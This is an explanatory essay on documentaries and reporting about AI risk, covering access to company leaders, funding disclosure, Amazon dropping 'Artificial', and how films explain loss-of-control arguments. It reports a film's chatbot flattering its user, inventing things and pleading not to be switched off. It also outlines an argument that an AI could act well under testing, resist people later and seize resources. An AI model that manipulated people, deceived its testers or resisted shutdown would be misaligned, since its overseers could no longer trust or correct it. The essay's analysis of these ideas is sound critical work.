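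### Films made without the leader

After months of unanswered emails and calls, Lough commissioned an engineer in India to build "Sam Bot", the imitation Altman in *Deepfaking Sam Altman*. Lawyers warned him about the risks. Liedtke reports that Lough felt Altman had given him licence when OpenAI released a chatbot voice in May 2024 that resembled Scarlett Johansson's, after she had refused to lend hers. OpenAI said that the voice belonged to another actress and that it had not intended a resemblance.

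In the film, Sam Bot flatters Lough, invents things and tries to talk him out of switching it off. Liedtke presents this as demonstrating the technology's tendency to manipulate people and preserve itself. The scene is vivid but weak evidence of that, because language models learn from human writing, including many stories in which a machine begs for its life, and Lough had asked for a bot that played a character. Researchers have to vary the instructions and repeat the test many times to find out whether a model resists being switched off.

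Lough told Nolan that he had learned little about Altman himself but a good deal about the technology. Viewers can learn much the same from a film made this way. It shows how easily someone can copy a living person and how quickly a user can become attached to the copy, but it can't reveal what Altman knows or plans.

Nick Holt took a different way around the problem in *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*. In his account, printed in *BTS* (Creamer, 2026), Channel 4 asked for a film about AI in 2024, when he and his colleagues had no scientific background and didn't know what "LLM" (large language model) stood for. They decided to leave out technical material and tell the story through people. They began with Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI. Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers and wanted to warn the public. Channel 4 scheduled the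 film for 12 November 2026.

Hassabis is the only company leader among the film's main interviewees, according to Variety's *Nick Holt on Tribeca Doc 'AI'*. Holt also interviewed engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after a long relationship with a chatbot. He sought an interview with Altman but did not get one. He didn't interview Musk either, although Altman and Musk's quarrel takes up much of the film.

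Holt filled the gap with archive footage and people who knew them. His team found unseen raw footage from the creation of OpenAI, and a clip from the late 1980s in which people in a television studio laugh at Hinton for believing that computers might one day think. The man who introduced Musk to Altman tells Holt, "I don't think Sam's goal in life is to keep everybody happy." Hinton calls Musk "completely irresponsible".

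Old footage has a major advantage over a new interview because the speakers didn't know how things would turn out. Weitzman describes Holt's cast as founders who have dramatically changed their minds about AI. Film from the time can show what they believed before, but not how they would explain the change. An editor can also make a clip seem to answer a question the speaker was never asked, so viewers need to see each clip's date on screen.

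Two other films from 2026 portray leaders from a greater distance. Alex Gibney's *Musk* is a documentary about Musk's worldview, and *Embrace the Air of Unreality* (International Documentary Association, 2026) is an interview with Gibney about access and AI avatars in the film. Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial* stars Andrew Garfield as Altman in the days around his firing, but it is a drama and can invent dialogue, so it isn't evidence of what anyone said.

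The history of *Artificial* shows that a company may affect a film without granting or refusing an interview. Dellinger (2026), in *The Reviews Are In*, writes that Amazon dropped the project after signing a big deal with OpenAI. The independent company Neon picked it up for release on Christmas Day. The order of events doesn't prove that Amazon dropped the film because of the deal. Vox Media also signed an agreement with OpenAI, in 2024, but DC/DOX's *Deepfaking Sam Altman* lists Vox Media Studios among the producers of Lough's film.

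### Reporting with and without the company's help

Reporters who write about a company at length can manage without interviewing its leader more easily than film-makers can, because they can use documents and unnamed sources and don't need to show anyone on screen. Three investigations of Altman show what reporters produced with different kinds of access.

Hagey, a reporter at *The Wall Street Journal*, drew on more than 250 interviews for her biography *The Optimist* (2025), including interviews with Altman, members of his family and many colleagues. The book is strong on his childhood and his rise as an investor. Its account of 2023 is unflattering. Hagey reported that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent directors long files of alleged lies by Altman, and that much of the evidence consisted of screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Altman's cooperation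 didn't stop Hagey from publishing what he would have preferred to keep private, and she had enough other sources to finish the book if he had withdrawn.

Hao wrote *Empire of AI* without OpenAI's cooperation. She interviewed about 260 people, more than 90 of them current or former OpenAI employees. She also travelled to meet Kenyan workers who had sorted disturbing text for the company and Chileans who opposed a data centre. Because she had no access to OpenAI's executives to protect, she could spend her time on people they would have been unlikely to suggest. The book has weaknesses, including a serious numerical error about water use.

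For *The New Yorker*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spent 18 months investigating Altman. StationLM's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies*, a summary of a podcast interview with Marantz, says that they examined whether Altman had told different audiences contradictory things. They drew on Sutskever's memos to the board and on notes about Altman's behaviour kept by Amodei, who used to work at OpenAI. The summary also mentions an allegation that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman proposed playing the United States, China and Russia off against one another. Brockman disputes the allegation.

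Memos written at the time are better evidence than memories, and a friendly interview would be unlikely to produce them. But Amodei and Sutskever, who wrote them, have interests too, since both now run companies that compete with OpenAI. The question TheWrap's critic asked of Altman applies to them as well, and their claims carry more weight when someone with nothing to gain supports them.

Unlike journalists, courts can compel a company to hand over documents and its executives to testify under oath. KQED's *What Did We Learn from the Elon Musk-Sam Altman Trial?* (2026) notes that Musk's lawsuit against Altman ended in May 2026 in a legal victory for Altman. A film-maker who interviews either man can now compare his answers with sworn testimony, which Roher couldn't do in time for *The AI Doc*.

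Tyrell and Tremper spent years obtaining interviews that almost no other film-maker could get. When Info-Tech Research Group asked them which of their interviewees people should look up first, both named Hao.

### How to judge an interview with a leader

The first test of an interview is whether it tells you anything you could not have known before. You can check by searching for the most memorable answer along with the speaker's name. If he gave the same answer at a conference two years earlier, as Altman did, the film-maker has recorded a talking point and revealed nothing new, though it may still be worth including for an audience that has never heard it.

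A well-prepared interviewer asks about something specific that the leader did, said or signed, and gives the date. General questions such as "Are you worried?" let leaders describe their feelings, which nobody can check. In a documentary, a caption or the next speaker can also supply the facts, so a soft question isn't necessarily a failure.

The second question on any subject usually matters more than the first, because leaders have prepared for the obvious questions and their first answers tend to be polished. If the film cuts away right after a good line, viewers can't tell whether the interviewer followed up. When a leader concedes a general point, such as that AI is scary or that nobody should trust one man, it is especially important that someone asks what the company will do about it.

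Viewers can also check whether the maker explains how the interview came about. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* opens with the interviewer saying that he has interviewed Altman twice before, and that he is making the transcript available to everyone because he is treating the conversation like one with the head of a public company. Readers can then judge the questions themselves, knowing that he may want to interview Altman again. A film has less room, but its credits could state who set conditions, what they were and who refused to take part.

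## Recognising promotion by companies and campaigners

A film can serve a company or a cause even if every statement in it is true. Whoever pays for it can pick a flattering subject and a director they trust. A company that supplies footage chooses what to film, and if it also controls the edit, it can remove an awkward scene without viewers knowing. A film-maker who has come to like the people on screen may not ask them useful questions. A film that closes by sending viewers to one organisation's website is recruiting for it.

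Promotion can still be informative. A company's engineers often explain their work better than anyone else, and campaigners may know a danger well. But if viewers know who had an interest in the film, they can look elsewhere for what those people would prefer to leave out.

### The films about Google DeepMind

Greg Kohs directed the two best-known films about Google DeepMind. *AlphaGo* (2017) follows the company's Go-playing program to Seoul, where it beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. *The Thinking Game* (2024) follows Demis Hassabis and his researchers over five years as they build AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

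Both films began inside Google. In Ain't It Cool News' *THE THINKING GAME Streams this Friday*, the producer Gary Krieg recalls that he was at Google Creative Lab, an in-house creative team, when Hassabis asked whether the lab could send a camera crew to Seoul. Kohs had worked for the lab before, so Krieg and his colleagues already trusted him. By their second day in Seoul, they had decided they had a feature film. Kohs went on to film other research teams at DeepMind. He says he could go anywhere in the building but couldn't tell one team what another was doing.

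Google paid for *The Thinking Game* and kept the copyright, according to The Express Tribune's *Inside the AI lab that made history* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* article. The funding of *AlphaGo* is harder to establish. Moxie Pictures lists itself as the production company and Krieg as one of the producers. Google clearly started the project, but it may not have paid for the finished feature.

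Google owns the copyright to *The Thinking Game*, so it can decide where people see the film. That doesn't prove Google approved the edit, and Kohs and Krieg don't discuss who had the final say in their interview.

Google released *The Thinking Game* free on DeepMind's YouTube channel in November 2025, and by January 2026 it had almost 300 million views. Google's announcement credits "the award-winning team behind AlphaGo" but does not mention who paid for the film. The Film Collaborative's page for festivals and cinemas names the director, producers and editor but no funder. Google also owns YouTube, so it was the film's subject, funder, owner and distributor.

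Kohs explains a good deal. Science & Film's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* says he shows clearly how people play Go and how many positions are possible on the board, about 10^170. No program could check them all, and experts had thought a program would need another ten years to beat a top player. Kohs knew nothing about proteins when he began *The Thinking Game*. He asked scientists to explain things as they would to a five-year-old, and he simplified his early cuts because test audiences could not follow them. The reviewer for Ain't It Cool News could explain afterwards why a protein's shape matters to medicine and how AlphaFold won a scientific contest by predicting such shapes.

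Kohs left out more about the company. Krieg says Hassabis told them early on to "focus on why we're doing it, not how we're doing it." That is good storytelling advice, but it also suits DeepMind, because the company says it works to advance science, which few viewers will oppose. Questions about how the company works would include who checks its systems and what Google expects to earn from them.

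Reviewers noticed such gaps in *AlphaGo*. Science & Film found only a passing mention of ethics and complained that Kohs hardly looked beyond the conference rooms. The Georgia Straight's *VIFF 2017* (2017) called the film gripping but too awed by the technology. Its reviewer objected that Kohs quotes the chess champion Garry Kasparov on the strength of a human working with a machine, without considering who built the machine.

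Kohs shows DeepMind failing in *The Thinking Game*, whose synopsis mentions "the crushing weight of disappointment during setbacks". A setback that a company overcomes makes its later success more impressive, so companies have little reason to cut it. A scene about a mistake that DeepMind never put right would be a better sign of independence, as would an informed critic who thinks DeepMind shouldn't be building such systems at all.

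The Express Tribune concedes that the film is "undeniably flattering" but says critics who call it advertising miss the point, because it shows the people behind difficult science. The film can do that and still be advertising, since a company will happily pay for a good science documentary if its own scientists are the heroes.

### Is talk of catastrophe a kind of marketing?

Some critics think the AI industry's warnings promote it, just as praise does. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Emily Bender says that "doomerism is another kind of AI hype", because anyone who says a system could kill us all is also saying that it is very powerful. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* made a similar case in 2023. It suggested that warnings kept Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried in the news and helped them look like visionaries,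 but acknowledged that both men might believe what they said.

The argument has five steps:

1. Leaders of AI companies tell the public that AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Their warnings make their products look extraordinarily powerful.
3. Investors and customers therefore give them more money.
4. Politicians turn to them for advice and adopt rules that suit them.
5. They give the warnings in order to gain these benefits.

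If all five are true, the warnings are marketing. They could still be correct, since an advertisement can be true.

Not every AI company talks this way. As Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg was sceptical about speculative predictions and wanted attention on current problems, yet Meta still attracted plenty of money for AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI companies with tobacco and energy companies, whose executives usually played down the dangers of their products. Warning people about what you sell would be an unusual marketing strategy, but it might work for AI because the abilities that frighten people are also the ones that customers want.

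The claim that talk of extinction attracts investment has less support. Investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023 to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains this better than talk of extinction does. A striking new product attracted investors and also made more people worry about where the technology was heading. They say there is no evidence that the worry caused the investment.

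Concern about catastrophe has sometimes brought money to AI companies. Musk helped to fund OpenAI in 2015 partly because he feared what Google might build. Bankman-Fried, who was worried about AI, led a $580 million funding round for Anthropic in 2022. But both men were backing companies that promised to be more careful than their rivals, which is different from investing because a warning made a product look powerful.

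The claim that AI companies warn of catastrophe to get friendly rules is partly right. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of doomsday encourages investment, weakens calls for regulation and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate. Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives were already influential because their companies are rich, and that warnings of catastrophe strengthen the case for regulation. In 2024, California legislators passed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, but OpenAI opposed it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI's opposition makes it unlikely that the company was trying to frighten the public into supporting such a law.

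A sceptic can argue that companies want only the rules they choose. Sam Altman asked the US Senate in 2023 for an agency to license powerful AI. In 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. That change doesn't prove his first request was insincere, but an interviewer should ask him about it.

Critics also say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little sign of this. They point out that Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extinction risk. His affiliation is relevant, though readers can check the evidence themselves.

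Motive is the hardest part to establish. The idea of an AI that rapidly improves itself beyond human control predates all of these companies. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and others were discussing it on the web forum LessWrong from 2009. OpenAI's founders therefore didn't invent the danger to sell ChatGPT, though they could still benefit from an existing fear. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic also believed that a careful company should build the technology before a careless one did, and acting on that belief has made many of them rich. Even someone who sincerely holds a profitable belief may find it hard to say how much the profit matters.

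The same warning also comes from many people who don't run AI companies, including academics who signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Some of these people still have incentives. In her review for Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt quotes the newsletter writer David William Silva, who says people who believe the warnings "are a market". Authors sell books about extinction, and campaign groups raise donations. But such rewards don't explain why a researcher would give up a stake in an AI company to speak out.

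Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of "AI 2027", left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares under clauses that OpenAI later said it would not enforce. Alex Hanna mistakenly told KQED that he works at OpenAI, citing him as an example of how doomers and boosters are often the same people. His refusal to sign is good evidence that he wasn't trying to sell OpenAI's products, though it doesn't make his forecasts right.

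Executives can also back their warnings with action. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the stage when a model learns from an enormous amount of data. He said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

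Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, responded in December with an estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That estimate measures the delay's safety benefit, not Anthropic's loss. Losing six weeks is a real setback for a company in a race, so the decision is some evidence that Amodei means what he says. But Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, will benefit from better security, and gets credit for its restraint. A film-maker would mislead viewers by presenting the delay as either a great sacrifice or a mere stunt.

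Because executives' warnings might be marketing, it makes sense to ask what they gain from a warning and what they have given up because of it. But the possibility of marketing is a poor reason to conclude that the danger isn't real, since the case for danger doesn't depend on executives' word. A film-maker can make this clear by having someone with no stake in an AI company explain the risk first.

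### Campaigns and the people who fund them

*The AI Doc* shows how closely a campaign can be tied to a film. Weiss-Blatt traces the film to the Center for Humane Technology's 2023 talk and says that it ends with an appeal for viewers to join the organisation's movement. On a web page for people who have seen the film, the Center offers a discussion guide, a policy report called *The AI Roadmap* and a campaign called the Human Movement, and asks for donations.

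The campaign has seven principles, and most are not specifically about extinction. They include testing products before release, holding companies liable for harm, not designing AI to imitate people, and protecting workers and personal data. Another calls for international limits on AI. Someone who worries about deepfakes and thinks extinction far-fetched could support most of them. The campaign's listed allies range from the children's charity Fairplay to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a foreign-policy think tank.

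Two of those allies have links to experts who appear in *The AI Doc*. Dan Hendrycks heads the Center for AI Safety, and Jeffrey Ladish works at Palisade Research. Viewers who join the campaign are therefore joining allies of the people who have just spent an hour alarming them. A film can legitimately ask this of viewers, but they need to know about the connection to weigh the request properly.

Weiss-Blatt reports in Techdirt that the Future of Life Institute gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000 for policy work and "messaging cohesion within the AI X-risk community", where "X-risk" means existential risk. "Messaging cohesion" suggests helping organisations that share a concern to describe it consistently to the public. The wording matters because the film presents Tristan Harris as standing between the frightened and the hopeful.

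Weiss-Blatt gives no date for the grant and doesn't say that any of the money went to the film. The grant for his organisation's policy work is a good reason to identify Harris as a campaigner, but it isn't evidence that the Future of Life Institute paid for the film's conclusions, even though the organisation's founders appear in it. Harris has been open about his hopes for the film, telling the Associated Press that he wanted it to be like *An Inconvenient Truth* or *The Social Dilemma* for AI. Weiss-Blatt also has a position of her own, since she writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*.

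Online video has similar backers. The charity 80,000 Hours runs the YouTube channel AI in Context. Its largest donor has been Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has long funded work on catastrophic AI risks. 80,000 Hours names its donors on its website, but people who find its videos on YouTube are unlikely to look there.

Smaller producers sometimes ask for money in public. In *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter*, Trazzi sought $4,950 to finish a video about a hunger strike he had led against Google DeepMind. He budgeted $6,750 for an editor, at $270 for each of 25 finished minutes, and $900 for a scriptwriter. A private donor had already given $2,700. The request is unusually open about what donors would be paying for, but viewers of the video also need to know that Trazzi organised the protest it covers.

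Philanthropists also pay for journalism about AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places early-career reporters in established newsrooms and has received money from Open Philanthropy. The center says its funders have no say in coverage, and the newsrooms' own editors decide what to publish. These rules can protect a story from interference, but funding can still affect which subjects get covered. An editor who gains a reporter to write about AI will probably run more stories about AI, even if nobody tells the reporter what to conclude.

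Companies and philanthropists have different reasons to influence a work. Google may earn more if audiences admire DeepMind. A donor who fears extinction from AI doesn't profit from frightening viewers, but people who depend on that donor's next grant know which conclusions the donor would welcome. In both cases, it helps to look for a point where the maker contradicts the funder.

### Why Amazon dropped "Artificial"

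Companies can also influence what audiences see by deciding which films to release. Amazon MGM developed *Artificial*, Luca Guadagnino's drama about Altman's firing and return. On 27 February 2026, Amazon announced a partnership with OpenAI. According to The Washington Times (2026), Amazon would invest $15 billion at first and up to $35 billion more if OpenAI met conditions that the companies did not specify. Coyle (2026) reports in *OpenAI film 'Artificial,' dropped by Amazon, finds a new home with Neon* that Amazon dropped the film in June, when it was almost complete and had cost $40 million.

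Amazon praised Guadagnino and said that *Artificial* would "be better served if it were released by a different studio". Screen Daily noted that Amazon gave no reason for the decision. According to TheWrap, Amazon denied that the film's subject or tone had anything to do with it.

An unnamed source told Matthew Belloni of Puck that the finished film was markedly darker than the script and the original pitch, and that Mike Hopkins, who runs Prime Video and Amazon MGM, dropped it after watching a cut. If the source is right, tone did matter, despite the studio's denial. Siegler, a technology commentator who quotes Belloni's report, argues that OpenAI mattered as well, because Hopkins must have known he was choosing between angering Altman and angering Guadagnino.

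Guadagnino hinted that Amazon had a business motive for dropping his film, but did not directly allege one. In *Guadagnino's OpenAI Film 'Artificial' Dropped by Amazon* (2026), he called such decisions "industrial policies that are certainly not new". He compared his case with CBS's 2003 cancellation of a miniseries about Ronald Reagan.

There were also doubts about the film itself. TheWrap's *Amazon MGM Dumps a Sam Altman Biopic* quotes an agent who read the script and called it "a big 'who cares' slog", although *Variety* had reported positive test screenings. TheWrap cites media reports that Netflix and Focus Features, which had released *The AI Doc*, also passed on the film. Their decisions suggest that a distributor could have other reasons to turn it down, but they don't show that Amazon had the same reasons.

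In October, Bogen (2026) stated as fact in *We saw 'Artificial' before everyone else* that Amazon shelved the film because of its business ties with OpenAI. The public evidence doesn't establish this. It consists of suspicious timing, an anonymous source who talked about tone, and a denial. Hopkins could have had several reasons at once. Internal messages, or an account from someone involved in the decision, would be much better evidence.

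Audiences will still get to see *Artificial*. Neon (2026) announced on 30 June that it had bought the worldwide rights from Amazon MGM. Bogen reviewed it after its premiere at the New York Film Festival in October.

Whatever Hopkins was thinking, Amazon had a conflict of interest, because it was deciding what to do with an unflattering film about the head of a company in which it had just agreed to invest billions. People learned about the conflict because the film was nearly finished and had a famous cast. The public usually doesn't find out when a studio rejects an idea for a film about one of its business partners.

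### What a work should disclose

A useful disclosure can be very short. The credits of Google DeepMind's *The Podcast*, which the mathematician Hannah Fry presents, include the line "Commissioned by Google DeepMind". Google could have put a similar line in its announcement of *The Thinking Game*. Vox has printed a fuller note with some of its articles on AI, stating that a funder of its Future Perfect section was an early investor in Anthropic and has no editorial input.

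The makers of a film or video about AI risk should tell the audience:

- who paid for it, and whether any of those people have money in AI or fund campaigns about it;
- who owns it, and who had the final say over the edit;
- which footage came from a company or campaign that appears in it;
- what conditions anyone attached to an interview or to filming on their premises;
- which speakers work for, or are allied with, the organisation behind the call to action;
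- who funds that organisation.

Most of this can go in the credits or on a web page. A company that paid for a film about itself should say so at the start, because many viewers won't reach the credits. The best place to explain who runs and funds a campaign is beside the QR code, where viewers decide whether to join.

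## Explaining how AI could cause harm

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* distinguishes following what someone says from understanding the process they describe. Documentary viewers can follow the sentence "AI might treat us as we treat ants" without knowing why anyone would build such an AI or fail to stop it.

### What an adequate explanation contains

An explanation for lay people is good enough if a newcomer could use it to answer a sceptical friend the next day. It needs to cover:

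1. how engineers make the system;
2. what the system can do now;
3. each step from there to the harm;
4. the evidence for each step, including any step that has none;
5. what would show the claim to be wrong.

Explaining how engineers make AI matters because most people picture someone writing instructions line by line. MIRI explains that engineers instead feed data to a neural network, let it fail repeatedly, and use an algorithm to adjust hundreds of billions of numbers until the outputs look right. Nobody wrote the resulting behaviour into the system, and its makers can't fully explain it. A viewer who doesn't know this will reasonably wonder why a programmer can't delete the dangerous line of code.

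An account of what AI can do now needs dated examples. According to MIRI, language models could do ten-second programming tasks in 2022 and tasks lasting hours or even days in early 2026. Viewers can picture that progress and check later whether it continued.

A film has to explain different steps for different harms. Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes to extinction. In one, people misuse AI, for example to create a biological weapon, or have an accident with it. In the other, AI pursues goals that conflict with human interests, and people lose control of it. A film that cuts between the two without warning leaves viewers unsure whether the danger comes from how people use AI or from the AI itself.

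A film-maker explaining how AI could cause harm would need evidence for each step. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used a drug-design AI system to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons. The experiment shows that AI can suggest deadly molecules, but a film-maker would need other evidence that a small group could make and spread them.

A speaker can say what would reduce the danger, even though nobody can test a forecast of extinction by waiting for the outcome. For example, researchers might learn to read a system's goals from its internal numbers and then correctly predict how it will behave in situations it hasn't encountered.

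### What viewers could learn from "The AI Doc"

Roher's experts say early in the film that engineers grow AI models rather than program them. The case for extinction then rests mainly on two ideas. According to Zvi, Jeffrey Ladish explains that power helps you achieve almost any goal, and that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. This is called instrumental convergence.

The other idea is that AI could harm people the way people harm ants. TechRepublic's *New Sundance Film Examines AI Anxiety, Power, and the Future of Humanity* quotes Connor Leahy as saying that people bear ants no ill will, but when an anthill is in the way of a new highway, it "sucks for the ant." (Zvi credits the comparison to Ladish.) Yudkowsky similarly says that if you share a planet with much smarter beings that want other things and don't care about you, you shouldn't like your chances.

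Neither idea explains why an AI would have other goals in the first place, which is the alignment problem. The reviewer for Big Picture Big Sound lists "alignment concerns" among the basics that Roher covers, so he may have conveyed the idea even though Zvi recalls no mention of the word. Viewers need to know why engineers wouldn't simply give the AI good goals, even if they never hear the word "alignment".

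Some viewers of *The AI Doc* seem to have left without an explanation of how AI could cause harm. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) called the film an excellent introduction to the debate in *Movie Review: "The AI Doc"*. But the first person to comment on his review came away from the film thinking that nearly all the pessimists feared economic disruption, concentrated wealth and human misuse, and that hardly anyone expected AI to "go off on its own to do bad things". Aaronson replied that Daniel Kokotajlo and several others in the film clearly say that AI is unsafe for people for much the same reason that people are unsafe for orangutans and dodos.

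Common Sense Media, which reviews films for parents, sums up the warnings as saying that a superintelligent AI will have no use for humans, so extinction will be imminent. This leaves out that the AI's plans might use up what people need, and that it might not care. Having no use for something isn't a reason to destroy it; people have no use for most beetles, for example, and generally leave them alone. The critic Vincent objected mainly to the lack of evidence, complaining that a speaker talks about AI making weapons without giving an example.

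We can't tell from three accounts what most viewers understood, and the commenter already favoured rapid AI development. Judging from these accounts, though, a viewer could probably explain afterwards that engineers grow AI, that companies are racing to improve it, and that something powerful can hurt us without hating us. But the viewer would struggle to explain why an AI's goals would differ from ours or why its makers wouldn't discover the difference by testing it.

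MIRI notes that speakers in the film repeatedly raise the lack of safety testing. It agrees that companies test too little, but argues that even excellent testing wouldn't be enough. Tests show how an AI behaves in controlled situations, but they can't reliably show what a far more capable one would do in a new situation. Viewers who conclude that more tests would remove the danger would be supporting a sensible policy but missing why MIRI wants to halt development altogether.

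### The loss-of-control argument in 150 words

Swoboda and colleagues set out this argument at length for philosophers. A version for the public could be as short as this:

1. AI companies are trying to build systems that are better than people at almost every kind of thinking, and they may succeed.
2. Engineers train these systems and cannot write goals into them directly, so a system may end up with a goal nobody intended.
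3. Whatever its goal, a system that makes plans will usually get further if it stays switched on and gains money, computers and influence.
4. It would therefore have a reason to behave well while people are testing it and to resist them later, and they might not find out in time.
5. If it were much more capable than people, they probably could not take back control.
6. Pursuing its goal could use up or destroy things that people need to survive, and it might not care enough to stop.

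So AI could cause human extinction, even if nobody wanted it to and the AI did not hate anyone.

Each numbered sentence is a premise, and people have serious objections to all six.

**AI may never become that capable.** In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought existing approaches were unlikely to lead to AGI. Rapid progress since then has weakened this objection. MIRI also points out that Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic, expects human-level AI to take "several years if not a decade", which is soon. However, AI could become excellent at mathematics and programming but remain bad at dealing with people and the physical world.

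**Training may give AI good goals.** Today's systems mostly do what people ask, and they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to our values. MIRI replies with the example of an AI trained to paint your house red. It might care about red houses, your approval, bright colours or moving its arm in a regular pattern, and you couldn't tell which by watching it paint. MIRI adds that xAI dealt with the "MechaHitler" incident by trying one patch after another until Grok stopped. That is evidence that developers lack precise control, but not that Grok had a goal of its own. The two sides disagree about whether good behaviour will last as systems become much more capable, which nobody knows.

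**An AI might not seek power even if power would help it.** Most accountants don't embezzle, even though the money would help them achieve many of their goals. An AI might likewise stick to a limited task or strongly prefer to leave people in charge. Power-seeking is more plausible in an AI that pursues an open-ended goal over a long time. Companies have a reason to build something close to that, because customers want AI that completes long tasks with little supervision.

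**People may notice trouble early.** Swoboda and colleagues call a popular version of this objection the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. If companies release gradually stronger systems, as Altman described to Roher, a weak system that tries to deceive its makers will probably do it badly enough for them to notice. But noticing only helps if someone acts on it, and a company racing its competitors may fix the visible symptom and carry on.

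**A brilliant AI wouldn't automatically be powerful.** It would still depend on power stations, chip factories and the people who run them. Commenters on Aaronson's review debated whether an AI could seize the world's electricity within milliseconds, and even one who took the general danger seriously found that implausible. But people could also lose control slowly. Zvi argues that if everyone has sufficiently advanced AI, they will all have to let it compete for resources and run their lives, which will effectively put the AIs in charge.

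**An AI in control might let people live.** One of Aaronson's commenters estimated that preserving humanity would take about 0.02% of the solar energy available on Earth. An AI might give up that much if it cared about us even slightly, but would have no reason to if it didn't care at all. This possibility makes extinction less likely but leaves much of the danger, because humanity would still lose its prospects if the survivors never regained control.

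A viewer who sees all six premises can also see how doubts about them combine. Suppose someone gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming that the earlier ones are. The chance that all six are true is then 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. That is much lower than 80%, but it would still be an alarming chance of extinction. Someone who thinks engineers will almost certainly solve alignment would put the chance far lower.

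### What the analogies leave out

Speakers often use a comparison in place of one or two of these premises. Swoboda and colleagues mention King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. The comparisons help with different parts of the argument:

| Comparison | What it helps viewers grasp | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ants and a highway | Something powerful can destroy something weaker without hating it | Ants didn't build people, test them or try to choose their goals |
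| Fetching the coffee | An AI has to keep running to finish almost any task | A system can be useful without resisting the person who switches it off |
| Painting the house red | Good behaviour doesn't tell you which goal produced it | Why an unintended goal would be dangerous |
| King Midas | Getting exactly what you asked for can be a disaster | An AI might understand what you meant and still want something else |

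The ant comparison is the most memorable, but it skips the most useful point of disagreement among informed people, which is whether people can shape the AI they build. Optimists think they can. Ants never had the chance to shape humans, so the comparison makes human control of AI look hopeless before anyone has argued about it. Aaronson's comparisons to orangutans and dodos have the same weakness.

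People can also easily replace the ants with another animal. A commenter on Zvi's review suggested that AI might see us as we see birds or fish and create nature reserves for us, or as we see goats and dogs and domesticate us. According to *The Promise and Limitations of Using Analogies to Improve Decision-Relevant Understanding* (Raimi, Stern and Maki, 2017), a good analogy should be accurate, start from something familiar, be novel enough to interest people, and lead them to correct conclusions when they extend it. But people who extend the ant comparison can reach almost any conclusion about how AI would treat us.

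A film-maker can keep the ant comparison and correct it by adding two sentences: "Unlike the ants, we are building the thing we're afraid of. So why can't we just make it care about us?" The next speaker can then explain the red house. This takes less than a minute and shows viewers where the comparison fails.

### Do scenario videos make an argument?

Some makers explain AI risk through a whole story instead of a comparison. The 80,000 Hours team chose the "AI 2027" scenario for its first long video because it wanted to open the channel with "a compelling story that viewers can sink their teeth into" (*80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*). One critic's main complaint was that the video told this story without arguing for it.

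Another critic said the video should have emphasised several caveats. The scenario depends heavily on its authors' intuitions, so someone who doesn't share them has little reason to accept the conclusions. Others who examined the forecasting model said its design largely determined the result, whatever data went in. The scenario also extends a graph of the length of tasks AI can complete, and researchers dispute the methods used to produce it. The critic thought the video implied that more experts agreed with the scenario than did.

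Rapid progress since 2025 has made the AI 2027 scenario look less far-fetched, but viewers still need to know which of its events were derived from evidence and which were guesses. The scenario presented 2027 as a plausible year, not as its central forecast.

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* describes how a story can make a whole chain of events seem probable or even inevitable, because each event seems to follow naturally from the last. Added detail usually makes a story easier to believe but less likely to come true, because every added event also has to happen.

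Unlike the ant comparison, scenarios include dates and events, so viewers can compare them with what happens. They can also show how several developments might affect one another, such as a race between countries and AI that speeds up its own development. A scenario video could keep these strengths and still make an argument by pausing at important events to explain why the authors expect them and what else might happen.

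In March 2026 the same team released a video based on Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Messinger and Floyd (2026) write in *New Video* that the team felt it had been "circling around the central message" and wanted to explain at least one full argument for the danger of losing control of AI. Aric Floyd, the presenter, interviewed Soares for five hours to understand his worldview.

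The team adapted the book's fictional scenario about an AI called Sable and set out the argument alongside it. They interviewed people with a range of views on the book, including the congressman Bill Foster, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump. The team also said where they disagreed with Yudkowsky and Soares. This design is better than the first video's because viewers can separate the story from the argument and hear someone question the argument.

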